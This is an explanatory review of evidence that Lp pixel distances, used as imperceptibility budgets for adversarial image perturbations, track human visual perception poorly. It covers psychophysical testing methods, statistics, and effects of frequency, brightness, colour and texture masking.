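# Evidence that Lp distance tracks human visual perception poorly

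## What an Lp distance measures and what it would mean to match human vision

An Lp distance measures how far apart two images are, using only the differences between their pixel values. Engineers have long graded compressed and restored images with a closely related measure, mean squared error. It had dominated signal processing for more than fifty years when Wang and Bovik reviewed it in *Mean Squared Error* (2009). Since 2013, machine learning researchers have also used Lp distances to decide whether a person would notice tampering in an image. This newer use relies on an assumption about human vision, which experimenters can test by showing people pairs of images and recording their answers. The assumption has several versions, and an experiment that refutes one may not refute another.

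### From pixel values to a distance

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels needs hw numbers, and a colour image needs 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales every value to between 0 and 1. Other researchers keep the raw integers from 0 to 255, so a change of "8" in one paper is normally the same as a change of "8/255" in another.

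Subtract the original image from the altered one, value by value, and the result is the perturbation, written δ. An Lp distance is a size for δ. For an image of n values the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and nearly all work on adversarial images uses one of these versions:

- L0 = the number of values for which δᵢ is not zero
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length
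- L-infinity = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The general formula approaches L-infinity as p grows without limit. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 unchanged. Definitions of L0 also differ. Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels, so a pixel with three altered colour channels counts once, whereas the definition above counts it three times.

The larger the exponent p, the more the largest changes count toward the distance. Under L1, a hundred changes of 0.01 are equal to a single change of 1. Under L2 the single change is ten times larger, and under L-infinity it is a hundred times larger. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 1, 2 or infinity as the value of p. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe that researchers default to these three values, usually without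 examining the choice. They tried values between 1 and 2 and found the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations at p of about 1.3 to 1.5.

Two other common measures can be calculated from L2. Root mean squared error is L2 divided by √n. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the width of the range of pixel values and MSE is the mean squared error, L2²/n. Wang and Bovik note that PSNR adds no information to the mean squared error unless the images have different ranges. For images of the same size and range, L2 and all these measures rank perturbations in the same order, except that PSNR reverses it because a higher value means a smaller change. Evidence from a human experiment against one of these measures is therefore also evidence against the others.

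The norms can disagree widely about the size of a perturbation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values. Suppose one perturbation changes every value by 8/255 and another changes only one value, by 0.5.

| Measure | Every value changed by 8/255 | One value changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 1 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 0.5 |
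| Root mean squared error | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 40.9 dB |

The change to a single value is sixteen times as large as the other change under L-infinity, but less than a third as large under L2. At most one of these orderings can match what a given observer sees, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

L2 and L-infinity distances can differ more in larger images. L2 always lies between L-infinity and √n times L-infinity, where n is the number of values in the image. In the small image, an L-infinity distance of 8/255 is therefore compatible with any L2 distance from 0.031 to 1.74. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for larger classifiers, the upper limit is about 16.2. An L2 distance therefore means little unless n is known.

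### Why researchers wanted a stand-in for the eye

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made small changes to photographs that a trained classifier had labelled correctly. The changed photographs were hard to tell from the originals, but the classifier labelled all of them as ostriches. They named such images adversarial examples. To find one, they chose a wrong label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that produced it, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.

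The result is startling only if people see no relevant change. A search program tests too many candidate images for a person to judge each one, so it uses a distance in place of human judgment. The formula for that distance must take little computation and be easy to optimise, and Wang and Bovik list both properties among the attractions of squared error.

In most later work, the researcher instead fixes a budget, ε (epsilon), for how far the altered image may be from the original, and looks for the most damaging image within it. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example as three conditions: the classifier labels the original x correctly, it labels the altered image x̂ differently, and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε, where D is some distance. Only the last condition relates to human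 perception, and checking it involves no human viewers.

One early argument for L-infinity was based on the precision of image files rather than on human vision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reasoned in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore a perturbation whose every value is below that precision. The argument holds for perturbations that small. One example is the perturbation in their famous picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, which is too faint for a standard 8-bit file to store, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). But a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight storage steps, and at that size the file's precision no longer determines what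 people can see.

Researchers acknowledged that Lp distance was a rough stand-in for human perception. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier suggestions that Lp norms approximate human perceptual distance reasonably well, but wrote that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses an L-infinity budget to capture perceptual similarity and leaves fuller notions of similarity to future research. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those 27, about a fifth assumed a good match to human perception without offering evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

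### What a distance would have to do to track perception

"L2 tracks perception" can mean that a small distance is sufficient for similarity, so people find x̂ similar to x whenever D(x, x̂) ≤ ε. It can also mean that a small distance is necessary for similarity, so D(x, x̂) ≤ ε whenever people find x̂ similar to x. Sharif and colleagues state the two conditions separately, and neither implies the other. An edit of a few pixels that turns one handwritten digit into another would count against sufficiency. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that counts against necessity. A viewer will hardly notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most photographs the shift produces a large Lp distance.

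Both conditions depend on the budget ε, and each holds trivially at one extreme. Sufficiency holds at a budget of zero because the only permitted image is the original, and necessity holds at 55.43, the largest possible L2 distance between two 32-by-32-pixel colour images, because no image is excluded. Gilmer and colleagues accept that sufficiently small Lp changes leave an image indistinguishable from the original. Sharif and colleagues allow that budgets below the ones they tested might guarantee similarity, though attacks might then fail. A claim that L2 is or is not sufficient must therefore specify the budget. An Lp distance would match human perception if a single ε satisfied both conditions.

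Sen and colleagues express this requirement in terms of human thresholds. An experimenter could start at the original image, choose a direction (every red value up, say, or random grain over the whole picture), and increase the perturbation until an average observer first notices it, then record the distance and repeat in other directions. If the distance models perception correctly, every recorded value is the same, and the barely noticeable images form a sphere around the original. If the values differ, no single budget ε can separate visible changes from invisible ones. For example, if observers notice one kind of change at a distance of 4 and another only at 40, any budget between the two admits visible changes of the first kind and excludes invisible changes of the second. Raising ε within that range admits more of those visible changes, and lowering it excludes more of the invisible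 ones.

An experimenter can test this requirement of equal distances without deciding which ε is right. The requirement also applies above the threshold of visibility. A distance meant to measure how different two images look should give equal values to equally conspicuous changes even when both are easy to see, and good behaviour at the threshold does not ensure this. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, observed that very few studies had examined whether models built on barely visible patterns also work for the larger distortions that most image processing produces.

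### What "similar to people" refers to

So far "similar" has stood in for whatever people are supposed to report. Writers on adversarial examples have used it for at least three different facts about an altered image:

- The change is invisible: someone comparing the image with the original cannot tell them apart.
- The image looks natural: the change may be obvious beside the original, but someone who sees only the altered version finds nothing suspicious.
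- The category is unchanged: people still give the image the same label, whether or not they see that something has happened to it.

Gilmer and colleagues make similar distinctions when they classify what an attacker might need. A person who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because paying viewers put up with visible damage as long as they can follow the fight. An intruder in disguise has to look like an ordinary visitor, but the guards have no original face to compare with the disguise. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change strictly indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling case. They add that how visible a change is depends on how long an observer can look and how motivated they are to find a difference.

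Invisibility is the strongest of these facts, because an altered image that nobody can tell from a natural original also looks natural and keeps its category. An altered image can look natural or keep its category even when people can tell it from the original. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately used an L-infinity perturbation of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, which people can notice on a screen but which would not stop a person with unlimited time from naming the animal correctly. They also insist that researchers misread the term "adversarial example" when they take it to require imperceptibility. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) drops the distance from the definition and counts any altered image whose true class is unchanged and which the model gets wrong, however visible the alteration.

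Researchers have used the same norm, sometimes within one paper, to represent both whether people can see a change and whether they would still put the image in the same category. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the panda perturbation, with ε of 0.007, as imperceptibly small, which is a claim about visibility. For handwritten digits they use ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, and justify it by saying that people can still read the digits, which is a claim about category. A later paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), treats Lp norms as the default measure of semantic similarity, which is closer to category than to visibility.

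How much an experiment proves depends on these differences. If people give a different label to an image inside the budget, closeness guarantees neither an unchanged category nor invisibility, because a change that alters the answer is not invisible. Sharif and colleagues found cases of this kind. If people notice a change inside the budget but keep the same label, closeness doesn't guarantee invisibility, but it may still guarantee an unchanged category. The strongest evidence that closeness is unnecessary for similarity is a change far outside the budget that nobody can see, because the changed image is similar to the original in every sense above. A large change that people can see but that doesn't affect the label shows only that closeness is unnecessary for keeping the category. Sen and colleagues make a related criticism of labeling experiments, since people may notice a change in a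 normal-sized picture well before they would call it something else.

### The rival measures

Two other full-reference metrics, which score an altered image against its original, are the main candidates to improve on Lp distance. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding small regions and gives 1 for identical images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which measures the distance between a neural network's internal responses to the two images and gives 0 for identical ones.

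Some recent papers report LPIPS and SSIM alongside the Lp budget and claim less for the budget itself. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892. For comparison, cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it gives an LPIPS of 0.074, and resaving it as a nearly lossless JPEG gives 0.006. The paper calls the perturbation small, concedes that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images, and does not claim that it is invisible. In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increases the mean LPIPS from 0.09 to 0.40 and lowers the mean SSIM from 0.85 to 0.47. The paper treats a low score only as evidence of low measured distortion, not as evidence that a person would miss the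 change.

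## Choosing what to ask human observers

Depending on the task, observers' answers show whether they notice a change to an image, whether the image looks natural to them, or what category they put it in.

### The tasks

Forced-choice detection is the most direct test of visibility. The experimenter shows the original and the altered image, and the observer must pick the altered one. Someone who sees no difference has to guess and will be right half the time. Because every answer is right or wrong, the result depends little on how sure a person needs to be before claiming to see a difference. However, the method needs many trials. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) used 1,500 choices to measure a single threshold, with 20 levels of distortion, 15 repeats and 5 observers.

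Adjustment is faster. The observer moves a slider that strengthens the change and stops when it becomes just noticeable. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) describes online studies that use a slider and laboratory studies in which a binary search chooses the levels. Each run gives one just noticeable difference (JND), which suits the equal-distance requirement of Sen and colleagues, since it calls for thresholds in many directions. But no slider setting is wrong, so a cautious observer will report a larger JND than a bold one with the same eyesight.

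Experimenters test whether an altered image keeps its category by asking people to name what it shows. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online workers viewed handwritten digits and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, so the baseline for altered digits should be that figure, not 100%.

When changes are large enough to see, an experimenter can show observers the original with two altered versions and ask which version is closer to it. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) prefer such choices to ratings from "imperceptible" to "very annoying", because observers understand the categories differently and the steps between them may be unequal. A statistical model converts the choices into a scale on which two images are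 one JND apart if 75% of people pick the less distorted one. Under this model, 91% pick it when the gap is two JNDs and 98% when it is three, so it is hard to estimate the size of large differences from the choices. The experimenter also can't tell from them whether either image looks altered on its own.

To measure whether an image looks natural, observers must judge it without seeing the original. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate images from -2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

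### From percent correct to a threshold

In a two-image choice, the percentage of correct answers rises from 50% for an undetectable change to 100% for an obvious one. The curve that relates the two is the psychometric function. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues fit it with

p = 1/2 + 1 / (2(1 + e^(−k(D − T))))

where p is the proportion correct, D is the size of the change, T is the threshold and k sets how steeply the curve rises. When D equals T, the exponent is zero and p is 0.75. Suppose that for some kind of noise T is an L2 distance of 4 and k is 1:

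| L2 distance | Correct answers | Trials on which people see the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 2% |
| 2 | 56% | 12% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 94% | 88% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% |

(The formula gives slightly more than 50% at a distance of zero, where the true value must be 50%.) The last column removes lucky guesses. If people see the change on a share s of trials and guess on the rest, then p = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2p − 1. At 75% correct, people see the change on half the trials and guess correctly on half of the rest. People can therefore still see some changes below the threshold. In this example, they see the change on about one trial in eight at half the threshold distance.

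With m answers to choose from, a guess is right with probability 1/m, and the formula becomes p = s + (1 − s)/m. In a two-image choice, 50 correct answers out of 100 give s = 0, because guessing alone would produce about 50. In a ten-category naming task, guessing alone would produce about 10, so 50 correct answers give s = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44. The observers recognised about 44 images and guessed the other 56, getting about 6 of them right.

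Observers who can decline to guess may score below chance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to ten category buttons, to separate recognition from luck. An observer who always presses it scores zero, rather than the 10% expected from random guessing.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, seem to have overlooked this problem. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked whether the first was altered, the second was altered, or "both images are the same". The volunteers were right 35% of the time at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance for three options and conclude that the smallest change is indistinguishable. But every pair contained an altered image, so a volunteer who saw no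 difference and said so would score zero. In *IAP* (2025), which offered four options including "both look clean", 28 participants identified the altered image in only 4.2% of pairs for one attack, far below the 25% expected from random choice.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe how compression researchers handle this problem. They count half of the "Not sure" answers as "left" and half as "right", which restores a guessing rate of 50%. If all the remaining answers at 4/255 in the face study were "the same", the corrected score would be 67.5%, well above chance. If many were choices of the wrong photograph, it would be much lower. The corrected score can't be calculated from the published error rate, which combines the two kinds of answer.

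### How the display changes the result

Mohammadi and colleagues write that the JND threshold has no universally accepted full definition, because it depends on display size, viewing distance, lighting and method. The way the observer sees the original has a large influence. In the flicker test of the standard ISO/IEC 29170-2, one picture stays still while another alternates between the original and the compressed version, often at 8 Hz, and the observer picks the one that does not flicker. Showing both versions in the same place requires less eye movement and short-term memory than showing them side by side, according to *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024). Tests under the successor standard, 29170-3, can also enlarge the images and double every pixel difference.

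These methods are deliberately strict. An image that passes a flicker test will almost certainly look unchanged side by side with the original, but one that fails may still look unchanged in ordinary viewing. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) points out that the flicker test also gives no scale of quality. The newer standard therefore adds comparisons of two altered images with the original.

Some studies of adversarial images remove the pictures after two or three seconds, while Borji's task has no time limit. Observers who see a picture only briefly have less time to search for a small change, so their results don't show what people would miss if they could keep looking.

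Vision scientists describe the size of an image by the angle it covers at the eye, which is 2 arctan(w/2d) for an image of width w at distance d. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, an image 256 pixels across is 6.4 cm wide. It covers about 6.1 degrees from 60 cm away, but only 3.1 degrees from 120 cm. Fine detail that is visible at the nearer distance may disappear at the farther one, although every Lp distance stays the same. For this reason, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues give their threshold for sideways shifts in degrees rather than pixels.

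Small test images raise the same difficulty. Borji enlarges CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels without smoothing, so each original pixel becomes an 8 by 8 block. On the monitor above, a change to one original pixel then covers a square 2 mm wide, instead of 0.25 mm at the original size. Smoothing would blur the change into its surroundings. A threshold measured on such enlarged images therefore applies only to the magnification and enlargement method used.

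### Instructions and inattentive observers

People find more tampering when they know to look for it, and more still when they have seen examples. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 online participants saw examples of clean and altered bird photographs, then judged 50 images one at a time. Most spotted changes at 4/255, and over 80% did at 8/255. The 50 images were five versions each of ten photographs, ranging from clean to 8/255, so participants could also compare an image with versions they remembered.

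*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower rates from a similar task. Its participants also knew to look for changes, but labelled only 27.4% of altered images as "perturbed" at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The studies used different attacks and different photographs, and either could have contributed to the gap.

Such percentages also need to be compared with the rate of false alarms. Flagging 42% of altered images is close to guesswork if people also call 40% of clean images "perturbed", but it is real detection if they call only 2% of clean images that. In the 2026 study, when the budget dropped to 8/255, people detected fewer altered images and wrongly flagged more clean ones.

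In a second experiment in the same paper, the instructions fixed the average selection rate in advance. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. All 40 were altered, but participants were told that exactly half were and asked to select the 20 most altered. The average rate therefore had to be 50%, regardless of what they could see. Participants selected images from two of the attacks about 30% of the time, and images from the other two 84% and 54% of the time. The lower rates mean that those images looked less altered than the others, not that people missed 70% of the changes.

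Online workers who click without looking push forced-choice scores toward chance. If a fifth of the answers are random, a true score of 94% drops to 85% and a true score of 75% to 70%. The measured threshold is then too high, and the change seems less visible than it is. This error favours a researcher who hopes to show that an attack is invisible.

Fazlija and colleagues use the most thorough checks described here. Participants must read five colour-vision plates without error and find the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. The main task includes six attention checks, and participants who fail two are excluded. Some of these checks show grossly distorted images, and others show pictures with a written instruction about which answer to choose. Of 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 the practice pairs and 5 the attention checks. Another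 16 left or had technical problems, leaving 74. Even so, the experimenters could not control the participants' screen resolution.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show invisibility

Suppose observers pick the altered image in 14 of 20 trials. Guessing gives a result at least this far from 10 about 12% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. But if the true rate were 70%, people would be seeing the change on 40% of trials and guessing on the rest. Twenty trials are too few to rule this out, so the result doesn't show that the change is invisible. Almost any change could give a non-significant result in a test with few enough trials.

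An equivalence test presumes that two conditions differ until the data show otherwise. The experimenter decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and concludes that the conditions are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in both directions. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points on their scale from -2 to +2, based on how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied across simulated groups of participants. For a two-image choice, an experimenter might treat anything between 45% and 55% correct as equivalent to guessing. Even if observers were right exactly half the time, passing the test would take about 270 independent answers.

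A result can differ significantly from chance and still fall within the margin of 45% to 55%. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed 93 workers an original and an altered photograph for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. They chose the altered one in 47.01% of 2,740 answers, and the paper calls the images "almost indistinguishable" from natural ones. If the answers were independent, this result would be about three standard errors below 50%, but its 90% confidence interval, from 45.4% to 48.6%, would lie inside the margin. However, each worker gave many answers, and answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Fazlija and colleagues use a statistical model that allows for this.

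Asking which of two pictures is real is a further weakness, because people may see a difference without knowing the answer. With a similar three-second task, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) found that workers chose recoloured images 47.6% of the time and concluded that the workers had a hard time telling them from real ones. Fazlija and colleagues later asked people to rate single images from the same recolouring attack, and people clearly rated them as modified. However, the attack may have needed stronger changes to fool the more robust classifier in that study.

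Observers' average accuracy can also be equivalent to chance even when some alterations are obvious. If the alteration is obvious in one image out of twenty and invisible in the other nineteen, observers will be right 52.5% of the time, which is well within the equivalence margin.

### Scoring a distance against human answers

Once people have judged a set of altered images, a researcher can check how well a distance predicts their judgments. Rank correlation compares two orderings of the images, one by distance and one by how different people found them from the originals. Spearman's version is

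ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images, d is the difference between an image's two ranks, and no ranks are tied. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. If the two orderings of five images differ only in that the first and second have swapped places, and the fourth and fifth have too, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

The choice of images strongly affects ρ. L2 could perfectly order ten strengths of blur and, separately, ten strengths of noise, but still do badly on all twenty together if people notice noise at much smaller L2 distances than blur. If the images span a wide range of quality, ρ can also be high even when a metric fails on subtle changes. Many metrics lose sensitivity there, so Mohammadi and colleagues evaluate metrics separately on high-quality images. Because ρ depends only on order, it does not measure whether a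 metric puts the limit of visibility in the right place. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues argue that a metric should reproduce both human thresholds and human ratings.

Percent agreement suits the task in which people choose the closer of two altered images. The score is the share of human answers that pick the image with the smaller distance. Guessing gives 50%, but the maximum is usually below 100% because people disagree. If five people judge three sets of images and split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, a distance that matches the majority every time agrees with 12 of the 15 answers, or 80%. A score of 70% on those images would be two thirds of the way from guessing to the maximum.

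## Why changes of equal pixel distance can look different

An Lp distance is calculated by taking the absolute value of each pixel change, raising it to a power and adding up the results, so moving the changes to other pixels or reversing their signs leaves the distance unchanged. The formula also doesn't include the original image, so a perturbation has the same size on a face as on a blank wall. People's perception of a perturbation, however, depends on its arrangement, its signs and the image underneath.

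### Same numbers, different pictures

Lp distance does not depend on where the changed pixels are, so two changes of equal distance can look different. For example, adding 16 to each of 4,096 pixels in a 256 by 256 greyscale image, with values from 0 to 255, produces a faint grain if the pixels are scattered at random, but a pale patch with straight edges if they form a 64 by 64 square. In both cases L0 is 4,096, L1 is 65,536, L2 is 1,024 and L-infinity is 16.

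Suppose a viewer stands far enough away that the eye blends each block of 4 by 4 pixels into its average. If the patch lines up with the blocks, blending does not alter it and its L2 stays at 1,024. The L2 of the scattered pixels falls from 1,024 to about 356, just over a third of the patch's, because most of them share a block with unchanged neighbours.

Wang and Bovik show that the signs of pixel changes affect how the image looks. They add 20 grey levels to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and randomly add or subtract 20 at each pixel in another. Both copies are the same Lp distance from the original for every p, but the first looks slightly brighter and the second is covered in grain.

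Wang and Bovik's best-known demonstration uses six distorted versions of a portrait of Einstein. One has stretched contrast, one is brighter, two have different kinds of added noise, one is JPEG-compressed, and one is blurred. They adjusted the distortions so that every version had a mean squared error between 306 and 313, a range of only about 0.1 dB in PSNR. The stretched and brightened portraits look nearly intact, while the other four look plainly damaged. Wang and Bovik let readers judge the pictures themselves and report no observer data. The demonstration is also evidence only against L2 and its relatives, since L-infinity does distinguish brightening from noise that changes a few pixels drastically. Their demonstration with random signs applies to every p.

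Human ratings support the same conclusion. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, give an example from TID2013, a database of distorted photographs with human quality scores. A JPEG version of one photograph has slightly less pixel error than a version with colour noise (a PSNR of 21.6 dB against 21.3 dB). But people rated the JPEG 1.66 on average and the noisy version 4.47, on a scale where higher is better.

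Across all TID2013 pairs with equal PSNR, PSNR identified the image that people preferred 51.1% of the time. The score has to be near 50% because a measure that rates two images the same can do no better than chance. A distance that Saini and colleagues built from a vision network's internal responses identified the preferred image in 79.9% of the same pairs, so people's preferences among images with equal pixel error are regular enough to predict.

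*Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) includes an informal comparison in which L1 matched the visibility of concentrated and evenly spread perturbations much better than L-infinity did. The researchers looked through a few hundred adversarial images and estimated when the perturbations became visible. At that point, the L-infinity distance was about 100 on the 0 to 255 scale for perturbations concentrated on the main object, but about 15 for those spread evenly over the picture. The average absolute change per pixel, which is L1 divided by the number of values, was about 15 for both. These are rough estimates from the researchers' own inspection, and people in controlled studies have noticed much smaller changes.

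### Coarse and fine patterns

Vision scientists use gratings to measure how visibility depends on the fineness of a pattern. A grating is a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Its contrast is (Lmax − Lmin)/(Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the luminances of its brightest and darkest points. Its spatial frequency is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast an observer can detect.

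*Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (Campbell and Robson, 1968) measured contrast thresholds for gratings over a wide range of spatial frequencies. The resulting sensitivity curve peaks near 3 cycles per degree, according to *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions*. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on the luminance and other properties of the pattern. It attributes the loss of sensitivity at high frequencies to the eye's optics and, for colour, to the density of its cone cells. At low frequencies, inhibition between neighbouring nerve cells reduces the response to gradual changes such as uneven lighting.

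A modern monitor shows about 60 pixels per degree of visual angle. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels then have a frequency of 3 cycles per degree, near the peak of human contrast sensitivity. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 15 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is much lower. Both sets of stripes are the same L2 distance from plain grey if their contrast is equal.

Fourier analysis, which splits an image into gratings, shows exactly what L2 assumes. As Wang and Bovik note, the transform preserves squared error, so

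‖δ‖₂² = Σ |Δ(f)|²

where Δ(f) is the suitably scaled strength of the perturbation at frequency f. Every frequency has the same weight. A distance that followed human contrast sensitivity S(f) would instead use Σ S(f)² |Δ(f)|². Using L2 on pixels thus amounts to assuming that the sensitivity curve is flat.

Campbell and Robson also tested square-edged stripes and found that, over a wide range of frequencies, only the amplitude of the lowest-frequency component determined the threshold. That component has 4/π, or about 1.27, times the amplitude of the stripes themselves. If smooth stripes become visible at an amplitude of 1, square-edged ones should therefore become visible at 0.79. The two patterns are then equally visible, but the square-edged stripes have an L-infinity distance 21% smaller than the smooth ones and an L2 distance 11% larger.

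Some of these thresholds are so low that the rounding errors of 8-bit images often exceed them, so Cai and colleagues had to feed their test patterns to vision networks as decimal numbers. This weakens the argument for L-infinity based on file precision. A change of a single storage step may be invisible as random grain but visible as broad stripes or as the edge of a band across a smooth sky.

Textbooks often illustrate the sensitivity curve with the Campbell-Robson chart, a grating that becomes finer from left to right and fainter from bottom to top. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, had 170 people fit a curve to the chart and take a standard test. The two curves differed, so looking at the chart can't replace measuring thresholds, even though the edge of the visible stripes is supposed to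 trace the viewer's own curve.

Frequency matters less once a pattern is easy to see. Peli (1991) describes an experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan in which participants adjusted the contrast of one grating until it appeared to match that of another with a different frequency. Well above threshold, participants set the two to nearly the same physical contrast, even where their sensitivities to the two frequencies differed greatly. Vision scientists call this contrast constancy. It means L2's equal weighting of frequencies is least accurate near the limit of visibility, and a distance weighted by S(f) could give too little weight to fine patterns that are easy to see.

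### Brightness and colour

How easily people see a brightness change depends on the background. In Blackwell's classic 1946 measurements, observers looked for discs between 0.06 and 2 degrees wide on plain backgrounds that ranged from near darkness to about 3,000 candelas per square metre. The thresholds come from more than 400,000 observations. HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results* page uses them as test data for its software, which predicts visible differences.

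Cai and colleagues summarise the two laws that describe such data. In bright light, the smallest visible change is a fixed percentage of the background luminance (Weber's law). In dim light, contrast sensitivity grows with the square root of the light reaching the retina (the DeVries-Rose law), so the smallest visible change becomes a larger percentage of the background luminance as the background darkens.

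Pixel values partly account for the rise in visual thresholds with luminance. The standard sRGB encoding uses more of its 256 levels for dark tones than a scale proportional to luminance would. On a display with a peak of 400 candelas per square metre, raising a grey pixel from 40 to 48 increases its luminance by 39%, from 8.5 to 11.8. Raising one from 200 to 208 increases it by 9%, from 231 to 252. The two changes are equal in every Lp distance. If Weber's law held at both levels, the darker change would be about four times as large relative to the visual threshold as the brighter one. If the square-root law held at both, the darker change would be slightly less visible, so the pixel scale lies between the two laws.

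Colour adds a further mismatch because an Lp distance weights red, green and blue equally. In sRGB, green contributes about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. Starting from grey, adding 8 to the green value changes luminance about ten times as much as adding 8 to the blue value. Lp distance also ignores whether each value goes up or down. Adding 8 to all three channels makes a grey pixel lighter, whereas adding 8 to red and blue and subtracting 8 from green makes it slightly darker and more purple.

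In David MacAdam's classic 1942 measurements of colour discrimination, an observer matched the same colours repeatedly, and the matches for each colour scattered in an ellipse on a colour diagram. The ellipses varied in size and direction from colour to colour, so no fixed set of weights for the three channels can make equal distances equally visible everywhere.

People also see less fine detail in colour than in brightness. Saini and colleagues therefore blur the colour, but not the brightness, of both images before comparing them. On TID2013, this raised the rank correlation between their distance and human ratings from 0.857 to 0.875. Poor sensitivity to fine colour detail is probably one reason people rated the photograph with colour noise so much higher than the JPEG.

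### Texture

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar frequency and orientation. Vision scientists call this masking, and the classic paper is Legge and Foley's *Contrast Masking in Human Vision* (1980). In experiments, the observer tries to detect a faint test pattern added to a mask, and the experimenter records how the detection threshold changes with the mask's contrast.

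Cai and colleagues describe how a mask usually affects detection of a test pattern. A mask too faint to see has little effect. Near its own detection threshold, a mask whose stripes line up with the test pattern makes the test pattern easier to detect. As the mask's contrast increases further, the threshold for detecting the test pattern rises. A random-noise mask also raises this threshold, but without the initial dip.

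Suppose that grain becomes visible on a smooth sky when each pixel changes by 4 grey levels, and that the texture of grass raises this threshold to 16. Grain of 8 levels would then be visible on the sky but not on the grass, although its L2 distance over 10,000 pixels is 800 in both places. An L2 limit low enough to keep grain invisible on the sky would also exclude grain of between 4 and 16 levels on the grass, where nobody would see it.

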